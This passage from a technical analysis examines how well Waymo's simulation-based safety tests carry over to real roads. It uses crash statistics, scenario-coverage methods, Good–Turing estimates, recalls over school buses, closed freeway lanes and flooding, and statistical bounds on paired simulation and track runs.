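Waymo's tests assume that other road users behave as the simulator predicts. In the Chandler study, the other road users did not react at all, which usually makes a crash harder to avoid. Waymo has modelled their reactions in other simulations, including those described in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), which were used to work out what would have happened if a safety driver had not taken over. If the simulated car slowed for a pedestrian, a model fitted to human crashes and near-crashes determined when the driver behind would brake or swerve. The paper argues that such predictions are feasible for the few seconds after a takeover, but not for long periods.

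The collision avoidance tests leave most of this out. If the car brakes hard for a cyclist and a van then runs into the back of it, the second collision is outside the scope of the test. The collision count also excludes impacts to the rear of the car and impacts while it is stationary. Kusano and colleagues reason that NIEON would have the same outcome in such cases, but a car that stops more often or more abruptly than people expect could still be hit in these ways more often.

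Waymo also assumes that it simulates perception well enough. The Chandler simulations reproduced the sensors' average performance, including their range and delays, but not its full variation. At 45 mph, a vehicle travels another 6 metres if it detects a turning car 0.3 seconds later than average. Scanlon and colleagues note that some crashes were avoided by small margins, so such a delay could have changed the result. The real recordings in the later tests reduce this problem, but only for the objects and lighting present at the track.

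Finally, the scenarios have to resemble the conflicts the car will meet. Kusano and colleagues tested this with 419 simulated collisions in which the Waymo car was the responder. The simulations followed moments when a safety driver had taken over during road testing. The existing scenarios did not cover 106 of the collisions (25%), including 46 that involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in unfamiliar ways. Waymo added the missing cases. The team concluded that the scenarios already covered most conflicts, but a quarter were missing, which is a large share for a library built from years of crash data and road testing.

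### The record on the road

By June 2026, Waymo's cars had been in 0.67 injury crashes per million driverless miles, regardless of fault. Waymo estimates that human drivers on similar streets would have had 3.77, which makes its rate 82% lower. For crashes with a serious injury or death, the reduction was 95%, or about three crashes instead of 58. The comparison excludes freeways and adjusts for the parts of each city where Waymo drives most.

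The size of the reduction depends partly on the human benchmark. Waymo increases the number of human injury crashes to account for the estimated 32% that are not reported to the police. Without that correction, the reduction would be about 74%. However, crashes in which an airbag inflated also fell by 82%, and Waymo does not correct those for underreporting. The reduction varies by city, from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco.

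The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an outside group, also found that Waymo vehicles crashed less often than human drivers. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites a Waymo study that found an 80% reduction in injury crashes after only 7.1 million miles.

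Waymo also publishes the figures by type of crash, which allows a rough comparison with the Chandler simulations. The table combines both simulated roles.

| Type of crash | Chandler simulations in which the car avoided a collision | Injury crashes expected of human drivers | Waymo's injury crashes | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles at intersections | 53 of 57 | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Single vehicle | 6 of 6 | 72 | 2 | 97% |
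| Pedestrian | 16 of 16 | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Cyclist | 4 of 4 | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| One vehicle hits another from behind | 2 of 5 | 169 | 88 | 48% |

Waymo's software did worst in simulated rear-end crashes, and this type of crash has also fallen least on the road. Rear-end crashes now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, although the published totals do not show how often the Waymo car was the one in front. The collision avoidance tests therefore give the least complete count of the type of crash that has become most common.

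The match is still weak evidence for the simulator. The Chandler crashes were all fatal and came from one suburb, while the road record covers injuries of every severity in five metropolitan areas and later versions of the software. Some of the simulated groups are very small. Much of the pattern was also predictable without a simulator, because a car that never runs red lights should have fewer crashes at intersections, and a car waiting at a light can do little about a driver approaching from behind.

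### Why a low crash rate does not validate the simulator

Waymo describes its crash record as retrospective validation, which is reasonable for its safety process as a whole. If software that crashed in common situations had often passed the simulated tests, the injury rate would probably be much higher. But the low crash rate may be due more to other parts of the process: Waymo also tests with safety drivers, expands its service gradually and has staff who can advise a car remotely.

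The car may also crash rarely because it seldom gets into conflicts, whereas the collision avoidance tests begin once a conflict exists. A cautious car would seldom need to brake hard, so it could have an excellent record even if the simulator badly mispredicted its emergency braking.

Simulation errors in rare situations could easily go unnoticed in the road record. Suppose a Waymo car encounters a certain manoeuvre by another driver once every 10 million miles. In simulation the car always avoids a crash, but on the road it fails one time in ten. Over 271.3 million miles, it would encounter the manoeuvre about 27 times and crash about three times. Nobody could detect three extra crashes in a total of about 180. The record also leaves out dangerous behaviour that injures no one, such as driving past a stopped school bus.

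The road comparison also uses a different benchmark. Software passes the simulated tests if it matches an attentive driver, but on the road its crash rate is compared with that of all drivers, including drunk and distracted ones. Waymo says it cannot readily calculate a crash rate for attentive drivers, because nobody knows how many miles people drive attentively. Its cars could therefore crash much less often than the average driver without this confirming the simulated finding that they match an attentive one.

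Waymo approves software for service only if it meets the company's criteria, so the driverless miles include none driven by releases that failed in simulation. Those miles therefore cannot show whether the failed releases would have crashed more often. They also combine many versions of the software, while each simulated result applies to a single version.

A direct test would compare predicted and observed outcomes case by case. Waymo's published crash data and its papers on the Chandler and collision avoidance simulations include no such comparison, and outside researchers do not appear to have published one. The closest is a study by Chen and colleagues, whose heavy-tailed model of driving also reproduced a lower crash rate for automated vehicles than for human drivers. They used Waymo's driving data but their own simulator, and compared overall rates rather than individual cases.

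Waymo already has much of the data needed for a better comparison between simulation and the road. Its cars record their surroundings before every crash, and the company estimates the change in speed in each collision between vehicles. It could simulate each crash from a few seconds beforehand, using the same software version, and publish how often the simulated car also crashed and at what speed. This would show only how often the simulation misses real crashes. To measure how often it produces crashes that did not happen on the road, Waymo would also have to simulate a random sample of conflicts in which its cars avoided a crash.

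## Scenario coverage and the situations Waymo's cars mishandled

A simulated test can expose a failure only in a situation that engineers have included. A quarter of the simulated collisions from Waymo's road testing matched none of its engineers' existing scenarios, which showed them how easily they could leave situations out.

Scenario coverage is how well a set of tests represents what the system will meet in operation. A simulator can be accurate in every scenario it runs and still miss most of what happens on the road. Waymo's recalls over school buses, closed freeway lanes and flooded roads show that coverage is hard to judge from outside a company, because a car can mishandle even situations its developers knew about.

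### From a description to a single test

Engineers usually start with a functional scenario, a description in words such as "on a freeway, another vehicle moves into the car's lane close ahead." They turn this into a logical scenario by choosing the quantities that matter and giving each a range. A concrete scenario has one value for each quantity, so a simulator can run it.

| Quantity | Range in the logical scenario | Value in one concrete scenario |
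|---|---|---|
| Speed of the car under test | 80 to 105 km/h | 100 km/h |
| How much slower the other vehicle is | 0 to 40 km/h | 30 km/h |
| Gap when it enters the lane | 5 to 60 m | 15 m |
| Duration of its lane change | 1.5 to 5 s | 2 s |

Suppose the car starts braking half a second after the other vehicle enters its lane, and slows at 6 metres per second squared while the other vehicle holds its speed. If the car is faster by v metres per second, it needs a gap of 0.5v + v²/12 metres to avoid a collision. At a difference of 30 km/h (8.3 metres per second), that is about 10 metres, so the car passes the concrete test with 5 metres to spare. At a difference of 40 km/h it needs almost 16 metres, and it would hit the other vehicle at a relative speed of about 11 km/h. Passing the concrete test is therefore little evidence that the car would avoid a collision elsewhere in the range.

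The cut-in example varies only the behaviour of another vehicle. Researchers in PEGASUS, a German project on testing automated driving, and in later projects sort the contents of a scenario into layers. The six usual layers are the road with its signs and markings, the structures beside it, temporary changes such as roadworks, moving road users, weather and light, and digital information such as radio messages. A developer can use the layers as a checklist and might notice, for example, that none of a million cut-in tests includes a traffic cone.

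### What counts as covered

In the simplest measure of coverage, a developer lists the elements of the ODD, such as freeways, rain and school buses, and counts how many appear in at least one test. An assessor can check the list easily, but a single test is enough to count an element as covered. A simulated school bus driving with its lights off would count as much as one letting children out.

Covering combinations of values is more demanding. With ten values for each of the four quantities in the table, there are 10,000 possible cut-ins. Adding four more quantities with ten values each, such as the rain and the angle of the sun, would raise the total to 100 million. Developers can reduce the number of tests by requiring only that every pair of values occur together in at least one test. For the original four quantities, 100 well-chosen tests are enough. But these tests include at most a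 tenth of the possible combinations of three values, so they could easily miss a failure that occurs only when a fast car, a small gap and a sudden lane change are combined.

Neither count depends on how often a situation occurs, but coverage of operational exposure does. It is the share of real driving, or of real conflicts, that the tests represent. Waymo's check of its scenarios against road testing measured this kind of coverage. Measuring it requires data about frequency, and a high figure can hide the absence of rare situations that matter a great deal. If a car meets a stopped school bus once in 5,000 miles and each encounter lasts a tenth of a mile, a set of tests without any school buses could still cover 99.998% of the miles.

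The EU's 2022 regulation on automated driving sorts scenarios by difficulty. Nominal scenarios are foreseeable, non-critical encounters within the ODD. Critical scenarios involve unusual events or conditions, such as heavy rain or glare, that may require an emergency response. Failure scenarios involve a fault in the ADS or the vehicle. These categories discourage a manufacturer from testing only near-crashes or only ordinary traffic, but they don't show how many variants of a scenario anyone has tested. A stopped school bus would normally count as nominal, since drivers meet one on any school day and only have to wait.

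Assessors can look for gaps in scenario coverage through the confirmatory tests in UN Regulation 185, for which they can choose the scenarios. An assessor who reads that a car drives on freeways could ask for a test with a lane closure that the manufacturer did not offer. A few dozen such tests can reveal poor coverage, but they are too few to rule it out.

### Estimating how much is still missing

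A developer cannot list the situations it has never thought of, but it can estimate how often they will occur. Suppose it has logged 10,000 unusual events and sorted them by kind, and 120 of the events are the only examples of their kind. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next event will be of a new kind is

number of kinds seen exactly once / number of events = 120 / 10,000 = 1.2%.

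The statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. An event picked at random from the log has a 1.2% chance of being one of the 120, the only events with no match among the other 9,999. The next event on the road will be compared with 10,000 events instead of 9,999, so its chance of having no match is almost the same. In a log of this size, chance alone makes the estimate uncertain by 0.2 or 0.3 percentage points either way.

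The calculation assumes that future events come from the same mix as past ones, but a new city, a first winter or a software update can change the mix. It also assumes that events are independent, although several cars in one fleet may encounter the same badly marked roadworks in one night. The log would then count that kind of event several times, when the fleet had in effect encountered it once. Any event the company doesn't detect is missing from both numbers in the fraction.

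The answer also depends on how finely the developer sorts the events. If "stopped school bus" is one kind, a second stopped bus is not a new kind of event. But if the developer also sorts buses by which side the car approaches from, the pattern of their lights and whether a child is in the road, many more events will be the only one of their kind. The developer should therefore fix the categories before counting, at a level of detail that matters for the software.

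Safety engineers also object that the unseen events may have a heavy tail, meaning a huge number of kinds that are each extremely rare. The Good–Turing estimate is still valid in that case, but it does not show how quickly more driving will reduce the figure. The table compares two fleets with the same estimate, leaving out the common kinds of events that also appear in both logs.

| | About 330 rare kinds, each 1 in 10,000 events | About 12,100 rare kinds, each 1 in a million events |
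|---|---|---|
| Kinds seen exactly once in 10,000 events | 120 | 120 |
| Kinds seen exactly twice | 60 | 0 or 1 |
| Chance that the next event is of a new kind | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| The same chance after 10,000 more events | 0.4% | 1.2% |

With the heavy tail, the developer would need almost 700,000 more events to halve the chance of meeting something new. Even if it studied every new event and corrected the software each time, it would meet nearly as many surprises the next month. A log with many kinds of event seen only once and almost none seen exactly twice suggests a heavy tail.

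Even a small chance that an event is of a new kind can mean frequent surprises for a large fleet. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) put Waymo's driving at about two million miles a week when the agency opened its investigation in October 2025. If the cars logged one unusual event per 1,000 miles, a 1.2% chance would mean about 24 events of new kinds every week. Most might be harmless. The estimate covers only novelty, and a car may handle a new situation well or fail repeatedly in a familiar one.

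### Stopped school buses

Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off with its red lights flashing. Waymo's cars usually stopped, but some then drove on. Waymo explains why in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it submitted that December.

Waymo had designed its software to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. This feature did not lead cars to pass stopped school buses until a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. The software could then treat a car waiting for a stopped bus as blocking it, and move the car to clear the way. The first case Waymo knows of occurred on 22 September. NHTSA says that on the same day in Atlanta, a Waymo car stopped beside a bus, then drove around its front and past the stop arm on the other side while students were getting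 off.

NHTSA opened its investigation on 17 October. Waymo found the cause that month and installed a fix in all affected cars between 5 and 17 November.

In a letter to Waymo on 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), the Austin school district (Austin ISD) counted 19 violations since the start of the school year. Five came after 5 November, when Waymo assured the district that updates were in place. In one, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stop driving when children travel to and from school, and Waymo declined.

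Some of those five cars may not yet have received the update, but that cannot explain a violation on 1 December, two weeks after Waymo had finished installing it. The district's police chief told Fox Business that the bus had been flashing its red lights for nearly a minute before the car passed (*US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school buses*).

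In early December, the district lent Waymo a car park and seven buses from different manufacturers. Waymo brought two cars to the four-hour session, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The district's transport director, Kris Hafezizadeh, described the session as a test and said that two or three more violations followed. Waymo filed its recall of 3,067 driving systems on 10 December. By mid-January, the district had counted 24 violations.

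One of the January cases had a different cause, an error by a remote assistant. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how an empty Waymo car stopped for a bus in Austin on 12 January and prompted a remote assistant to say whether the bus had active signals. The assistant, in Michigan, wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while children were boarding. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

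The NTSB then began investigating another Austin case, from 25 March (Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus*). In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether Waymo's update was adequate. Most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

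### What the car park session can and cannot show

Waymo told FOX 7 Austin that the session was "collaborative data collection of various light patterns and conditions" (*Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*). Neither Waymo nor the district has described a pass criterion or a prediction that a later violation could contradict. Engineers also need time to turn new recordings into new software, so the cars that passed buses later in December may not have benefited from the session. The violations that followed the session are therefore not evidence about how well track tests predict behaviour on the road.

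The violations are better evidence about the November update. Waymo writes in its recall report that it released the update "following successful validation" but does not describe the method. The validation may have been sound for the fault it addressed, but if Waymo tested only whether a waiting car still moved off to clear the bus's path, it would have learned nothing about other reasons a car might pass a bus. On 12 January, the car waited as intended until a remote assistant gave it the wrong answer. A test of that case would have to include the assistant and the images the assistant sees, much as Boeing's simulator tests would have had to include the misleading alarms.

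Safety researcher Philip Koopman writes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the December recall did not fully fix the problem. Waymo says its performance improved materially after the update, and it told Axios in *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* that its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses. Both can be right, because the cars could commit violations less often and still commit some.

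The Austin figures are consistent with some improvement. The district counted about 1.5 violations a week up to 20 November, then five in the next eight weeks, but the later period included school holidays and five is a small number. The update may have helped even though NHTSA found that most incidents came after it, because the fault had existed for only about two months before the update and the fleet has since grown. Waymo has since said that it has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

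To compare Waymo's cars with human drivers, we would need to know how many stopped school buses each encountered. Cameras on Austin's buses record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year, while Waymo's cars made 24 in about five months, but people drive far more miles there. Those 24 violations would mean that Waymo's cars illegally passed one in 100 stopped buses if they had met 2,400, or one in 1,000 if they had met 24,000. We would also need the number of encounters to tell whether the update had worked.

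### Closed freeway lanes

In 2026, Waymo's cars had similar trouble with roadworks. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), another report written by Waymo, lists 13 events on three days. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' ability to recognise closures.

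On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered closed lanes another way, by driving between the cones from the next lane. Waymo says the software either put too much weight on avoiding other hazards or did not recognise the construction zone. Better information about closed ramps would not necessarily have prevented either error.

Waymo restricted freeway driving again and recalled 3,871 driving systems. From 16 June, it installed software that recognised construction zones better, gave them higher priority and slowed the car when it might be in one. The company also changed how it identified planned closures and gave remote staff more ways to help. It began to resume freeway operations on 25 June, four days before the last car received the update. This was probably not a full return to passenger service, since *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reported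 the return on 29 July.

The cars soon entered closed lanes again, in eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). That week, another car appeared to try to get around California Highway Patrol officers who were holding back traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways. A spokesperson told KQED that the incidents had followed corrective actions taken after the events of 18 May (*'Hazard to Public Safety'*, 2026).

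Waymo stopped driving on freeways nationwide and issued another recall, covering 4,488 vehicles. It had no final fix at the end of November. Waymo says that nobody was hurt and that the cars hit nothing.

These counts show that the June update did not solve the problem, but they cannot show whether it helped, because Waymo has not said how many closures its cars passed correctly. The number of closures a fleet encounters also affects how much testing it needs. If a developer simulated 3,000 closures chosen at random from real ones, the simulator was accurate and no car entered a closure, the 3/n rule would put the entry rate below one in 1,000 with 95% confidence. At a rate just under that limit, a fleet that encountered 10,000 closures a month could still enter about ten of them. A test programme that is ample for a few dozen cars may therefore be too small for several thousand.

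Waymo does not explain in the June recall report how it tested the update. According to EVMagz, the company combined simulation, closed-course trials and driving on real roads before it first offered freeway rides. Waymo engineer Pierre Kreitmann said that critical events are less frequent on freeways, which makes it harder to expose the system to them. Waymo may have tested the update the same way, but it is unclear from the report and the later incidents whether the simulated cars stayed out of the lanes that the real cars entered.

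### The flooded lane

Waymo recalled its cars after an empty one drove into a flooded lane in San Antonio in April 2026, Quartz reports. The fault was that on faster roads, a car that detected a lane too flooded to drive through might slow down without stopping, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

A developer could miss this fault by testing only whether the sensors detect the water, or by testing floods only on slow streets. In either case, the developer might still mark "flooded road" as tested in a table of ODD elements.

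### Left out of the tests, or included and still mishandled

When a car fails on the road, its developer needs to know whether the tests had covered the situation. If they had not, the developer has to add the missing scenario and look for others like it. If the simulated car had handled the same situation correctly, adding more scenarios will not help until engineers find out why the simulator gave a false pass. The table summarizes the relevant evidence from Waymo's recall reports and the NTSB's account.

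| Situation | Immediate cause | Reason to think Waymo knew of the situation |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped school buses, autumn 2025 | The car moved off to avoid blocking the bus | The software was already yielding to the bus |
| Stopped school bus, 12 January 2026 | A remote assistant gave a wrong answer | The car asked specifically about the bus's signals |
| Closed ramps in Phoenix | The car did not recognise the closure signs | Road authorities had planned the closures in advance |
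| Coned-off lanes in the Bay Area | The car gave priority to other hazards or did not recognise the zone | Waymo had reviewed the Phoenix events a month earlier |
| Flooded lane | The car slowed but did not stop | The software could detect flooding |

None of these situations was a complete surprise, and several involved features that Waymo had built to handle them. A Good–Turing estimate would have been little help in predicting them. After the first few cases, each new one would have lowered the estimate slightly, because it added to the total without adding a new kind.

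Waymo may have missed a narrower case. In the autumn of 2025, the dangerous combination was a stopped bus, a car whose software classified it as being in the way, and a new prediction method. Rerunning an older stopped-bus test with the new release could have exposed the fault, but only if the simulated car stood where the software would classify it as an obstacle.

Waymo may also have run the right scenario with the wrong pass criterion. Its collision avoidance tests measure collisions and the risk of serious injury. A simulated car that drove past a stopped bus and hit nobody would have passed such a test, however accurate the simulator was. Waymo also tests its software in other ways, but it has not published which of those tests included school buses before September 2025. The public evidence is therefore not enough to determine whether these failures came from missing scenarios, unsuitable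 criteria or false passes.

The police traffic break is the scenario Waymo is most likely to have left out of its testing. Officers create one by driving slowly across the lanes to hold back the vehicles behind them, so maps can't show it in advance. The second November recall concerned a related weakness, in which cars did not stay stopped for police hand signals. Rivers reports that Waymo corrected this fault before filing the recall. Waymo has not disclosed whether it had tested either situation beforehand.

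Waymo temporarily reduced the ODD in response to its problems with floods and freeways. According to NHTSA, it had tightened its weather limits and updated its maps by 20 April, while it was still developing a permanent correction for the flood fault. Reducing the ODD can be safer than relying on a hurried software change, and it leaves fewer situations for the tests to cover. It works best when the car or its operator can easily tell where the boundary lies. Cars can reliably stay off freeways because maps show all of them, but a map can't show which road will flood in the next hour. The developer therefore still has to test how the car behaves when a road floods before the car receives a warning.

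## What must be shown before a result carries over

An outside assessor could more easily find out why Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses if the company had published its whole argument that test results carry over to the road, with each assumption stated as a separate claim. The earlier cases help identify those assumptions.

### The cases side by side

| Substitution | Real reference data | Validated range | Claim | Outcome |
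|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training in a simulator instead of the aircraft | Recorded flight tests | Listed tasks, one aircraft configuration | The pilot can perform the tasks in the aircraft | Decades of routine use, but no figure for its own effect on safety |
| A simulator with disabled controls instead of a real wake (Flight 587) | No flight tests at such extreme attitudes | Disputed | The pilot can recover from an upset | The exercise may have taught harmful use of the rudder |
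| A stabilizer movement instead of a failed sensor (737 MAX) | None for a crew facing all the alerts | None for the full set of alerts | Pilots will promptly counter MCAS | Three crews did not respond as Boeing had assumed, and two aircraft crashed |
| Monte Carlo landings instead of millions of real ones | About 100 test landings | Tested winds and airports, with limited extrapolation | Fewer than one landing in a million is short | Still in use, though confirming the rate would take about three million landings |
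| An equation to predict damage to Columbia's wing | Tests with debris of about 3 cubic inches | Small debris hitting tiles | The foam did no dangerous damage | The foam was about 400 times larger, and the shuttle broke up |
| A digital twin instead of a track (GoMentum) | 23 track runs | Seven cases of one manoeuvre | The car passes or fails as simulated | The track confirmed 5 of 8 unsafe results and contradicted 1 of 15 safe ones |
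| Sprinklers instead of natural rain | Over 10,000 one-minute rain samples | Up to 20 mm/h | The lidar responds as in natural rain | One setting was equivalent to anything from 5.5 to 13.2 mm/h |
| Generated images instead of camera images | 96 real frames | Three scenes, three networks | The network uses the same evidence in both | Similar outputs gave almost no assurance of this |
| Dangerous virtual traffic instead of ordinary driving | Driving records from Ann Arbor | Crash rates within the traffic model | The car's crash rate on real roads | The weighting worked in simulation, with no check on real roads |
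| Simulated trials instead of some real ones (robot arm) | 60 paired trials | Objects like those in the pairs | The robot's real success rate | Savings of over 20% in two tests and none for a nearly perfect policy |
| Simulated conflicts instead of real ones (Waymo) | About 70 track scenarios before each launch | Mostly pedestrian and cyclist dummies | The car avoids collisions as well as an attentive driver | 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but no published case-by-case comparison |

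The best-supported claims in the table are narrow and concern quantities that engineers can measure on the real system, such as an aircraft's turning radius. Some of the failures came from inaccurate physics, and others came from leaving something important out of the test or using a model outside its validated range.

### The transfer argument in CAE

The argument uses Bloomfield and Netkachova's substitution block. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021) defines the block as turning a claim about one object into a claim about an "equivalent object". *Justifying the Dependability and Security of Business-Critical Blockchain-based Applications* (2021) gives a simulated system as an example of an equivalent object. No simulator is equivalent to a road in every respect, so the side-claims must specify which respects matter.

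For a car that must brake for pedestrians, the argument could be:

- Parent claim: on the roads in its ODD, the car fails in fewer than 5 in 1,000 encounters with pedestrians.
- Subclaim: in the simulator, it fails in fewer than 2 in 1,000 such encounters.
- Side-claims:
  1. The developer tested the same system that it will deploy.
  2. The developer has found the differences between simulator and road that could change a verdict, and they hide a real failure in fewer than 3 in 1,000 encounters.
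  3. The encounters are within the validated range, or other evidence justifies the extrapolation.
  4. The simulated encounters represent those in operation.
  5. The calculation does not count tests that share a model error as independent evidence.
  6. The developer has reassessed the evidence after every relevant change.

The figures can be added because the simulator either reproduces a real failure or hides it. The subclaim is also an inference, since the logs may show only that the car passed 2,000 runs. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes substitution as converting "something measured" into "something useful". The developer can use statistics to estimate the failure rate in the simulator from the logs, but needs the side-claims to infer the failure rate on the road.

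Assessors can test each side-claim by looking for defeaters, which are reasons it might not hold. Bloomfield and colleagues distinguish rebutting defeaters, which give reason to believe a claim is false, from undercutting ones, which only cast doubt on it. If the car repeatedly passes a case in simulation and then hits a dummy in the same case on the track, the results rebut the claim that the simulator hides few failures. If every comparison took place on dry tarmac, that would undercut the claim.

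### The same system, with the important differences found

The system a developer tests can easily differ from the one it deploys. In the POLARIS experiments, the policies run on simulated robot arms had extra training that those run on the real arms lacked. An assessor can compare software versions, network weights and sensor calibration, then feed the same recording to the test computer and the car's computer and compare their outputs and delays. The deployed system may also include people, such as the remote assistant whose wrong answer led a Waymo car to pass a school bus.

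Developers can miss an important difference between simulation and reality, as happened with Habitat's wall-sliding robots. To look for such differences, a developer can work out how large an error in each simulated component would reverse the verdict. For example, a car must slow at 6.4 metres per second squared or more to stop within 15 metres from 50 km/h. If the simulator assumes 8, the verdict holds for a loss of grip of up to 20%, and the developer can then measure grip on wet roads to check whether the real loss is greater.

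Errors can also combine, so Lambertenghi and colleagues recommend varying discrepancies both individually and jointly to find out when their effects amplify or cancel one another. If a plausible discrepancy could reverse a pass, they suggest leaving the verdict unresolved and using it to decide what to measure next. This method covers only discrepancies someone has thought of, so developers should also repeat a random sample of simulated passes in reality.

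Even data from real operation may depend on a simulation. If a safety monitor makes the car brake, nobody sees what would have happened without the braking. Salako and Muhammad (2026) explain in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that engineers have to reconstruct that outcome to judge whether the braking was necessary, and that the answer depends on the model they use.

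The records also have to distinguish between types of error. If a log shows only that the monitor made four mistakes in 50,000 decisions, all four might be unnecessary interventions, or all four might be failures to intervene in dangerous situations. Salako and Muhammad found that data without this detail can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when assessors try to use them conservatively.

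### Range and representativeness

Columbia is the clearest case of a claim outside the validated range. The limits of that range are harder to see when several conditions vary together. Suppose a developer has compared simulated and real braking at up to 50 km/h on dry roads and at up to 20 km/h on wet ones. A table listing "0 to 50 km/h" and "dry and wet" would make a wet stop at 50 km/h look validated, although nobody has tested one. Developers should record which combinations they tested as well as the separate ranges. The rules for automatic landing show how to justify a small extrapolation, from a 12-knot crosswind to 15 knots, with evidence that the autopilot still has control in reserve.

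A scenario can have accurate physics and still fail to represent real operation, as Boeing's did because it left out the other warnings. To support a claim about a failure rate, the scenarios must also occur in the same proportions as in real operation, or the developer must correct for the difference.

Salako and Muhammad restrict their calculation to an "operational slice", a set of conditions such as daytime driving through dry urban junctions with traffic lights at 10 to 15 metres per second. They treat the same conditions in a different speed range as another slice. Narrow slices make the data more uniform, but each slice needs enough data to support its own claim. To combine slices, the developer must also know how often each one occurs.

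### Errors that every test shares

A wrong assumption can affect an entire simulation. When Chen and colleagues assumed that driving errors were normally distributed, large errors were far too rare on every simulated mile, so simulating more miles would not have corrected the crash rate.

Suppose an assessor initially considers a car equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and thinks there is a 10% chance, independent of the car's safety, that the simulator has a flaw that makes every car pass. A very long series of passes rules out only an unsafe car in a sound simulator. The remaining possibilities are a safe car in a sound simulator, with an initial probability of 45%, a safe car in a flawed one, at 5%, and an unsafe car in a flawed one, also at 5%. The probability that the car is unsafe therefore falls from 50% to 5/55, or about 9%, and more passes cannot reduce it further. The probability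 of a flaw rises from 10% to about 18%. To learn more about the car, the assessor needs a test that a flawed simulator would be likely to fail, such as predicting a measured stopping distance.

### Reassessment after changes

The evidence applies to a particular combination of driving system, simulator and operating conditions. When one of these changes, the developer has to work out which comparisons are still relevant. Lambertenghi and colleagues warn against assuming that all the old evidence remains valid or that none of it does.

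| Change | Evidence that usually remains useful | What the developer should repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New simulator release | Real recordings and track results | The simulated half of the paired tests |
| Retrained pedestrian detector | Measured stopping distances | Simulated and paired tests that involve pedestrian detection |
| Different tyres | Comparisons of real and simulated sensor data | Braking measurements and the simulated tests that depend on them |
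| Service in a new city | Brake and tyre comparisons for the same conditions | The check that the scenarios represent operation, and paired tests of anything new |

Reassessing a new simulator often takes less work than reassessing new driving software, because the results from the real car remain valid. But an update can make the simulator more accurate in some conditions and less accurate in others, so the developer has to rerun tests whose simulated results previously matched the real car's well.

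Waymo's August 2025 release shows why retesting only the changed component is not enough. A developer who checked only the accuracy of the new predictions could have found an improvement and missed that the cars would now pass stopped school buses. Lambertenghi and colleagues propose experiments that compare targeted retesting with repeating all the tests, to measure how much physical testing the targeted approach saves and which important disagreements it misses.

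Developers can use statistical methods to apply some road evidence to a new version. Salako and Muhammad describe work in which safe driving before a change counts as evidence for the new version, if the developer can justify assuming that the change was an improvement. That assumption would have been wrong for the August release, at least around school buses.

Changes in the surroundings are harder to notice because they are not labelled with version numbers, as software changes are. Developers can monitor the data from their cars for unfamiliar patterns, but obvious changes don't always affect safety, and a small one, such as a new pattern of lights on school buses, may matter a great deal.

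### What 60 paired runs can prove

A developer might try to support the side-claim about hidden failures by counting paired tests. Suppose it simulates 2,000 encounters chosen at random from operation, and the car passes them all. It also runs 60 random encounters both in simulation and in reality, and the car passes every one in both.

With no failures in n runs, the general form of the 3/n rule gives an upper bound on the failure probability of

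1 − δ^(1/n),

where δ is the permitted chance of error. To have 95% confidence in both bounds together, the developer can allow 2.5% for each. The bound on simulated failures is then 1 − 0.025^(1/2000), or about 0.18%. The bound on encounters that the car passes in simulation and fails in reality is 1 − 0.025^(1/60), or about 6.0%. Together they put the real failure rate below about 6.1%.

But the 60 real runs alone, using the full 5%, give a bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/60), or about 4.9%, so adding the simulation has made the result worse. More simulated runs would not solve the problem, because the 60 pairs would still give a bound of 4.9% even if the developer knew that the car never failed in simulation. As with the nearly perfect robot policy, there is too little variation for the simulator to predict.

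The same problem affects the braking argument. Showing by counting alone that the simulator hides fewer than 3 failures in 1,000 encounters would take about 1,230 paired runs at 97.5% confidence. Directly testing the parent claim that the car fails in fewer than 5 of every 1,000 encounters would take only about 600 real runs at 95% confidence.

For rare failures, simulation therefore helps only if the developer has reason to expect it to match real operation beyond the pairs already compared. Suppose the real and simulated stopping distances in the 60 pairs are equal on average, with a standard deviation of 0.15 metres in their differences. The developer accepts a simulated pass only if the car stops with at least 0.6 metres, or four standard deviations, to spare. If the differences follow a normal distribution, the real car would need that entire margin or more about once in 30,000 encounters.

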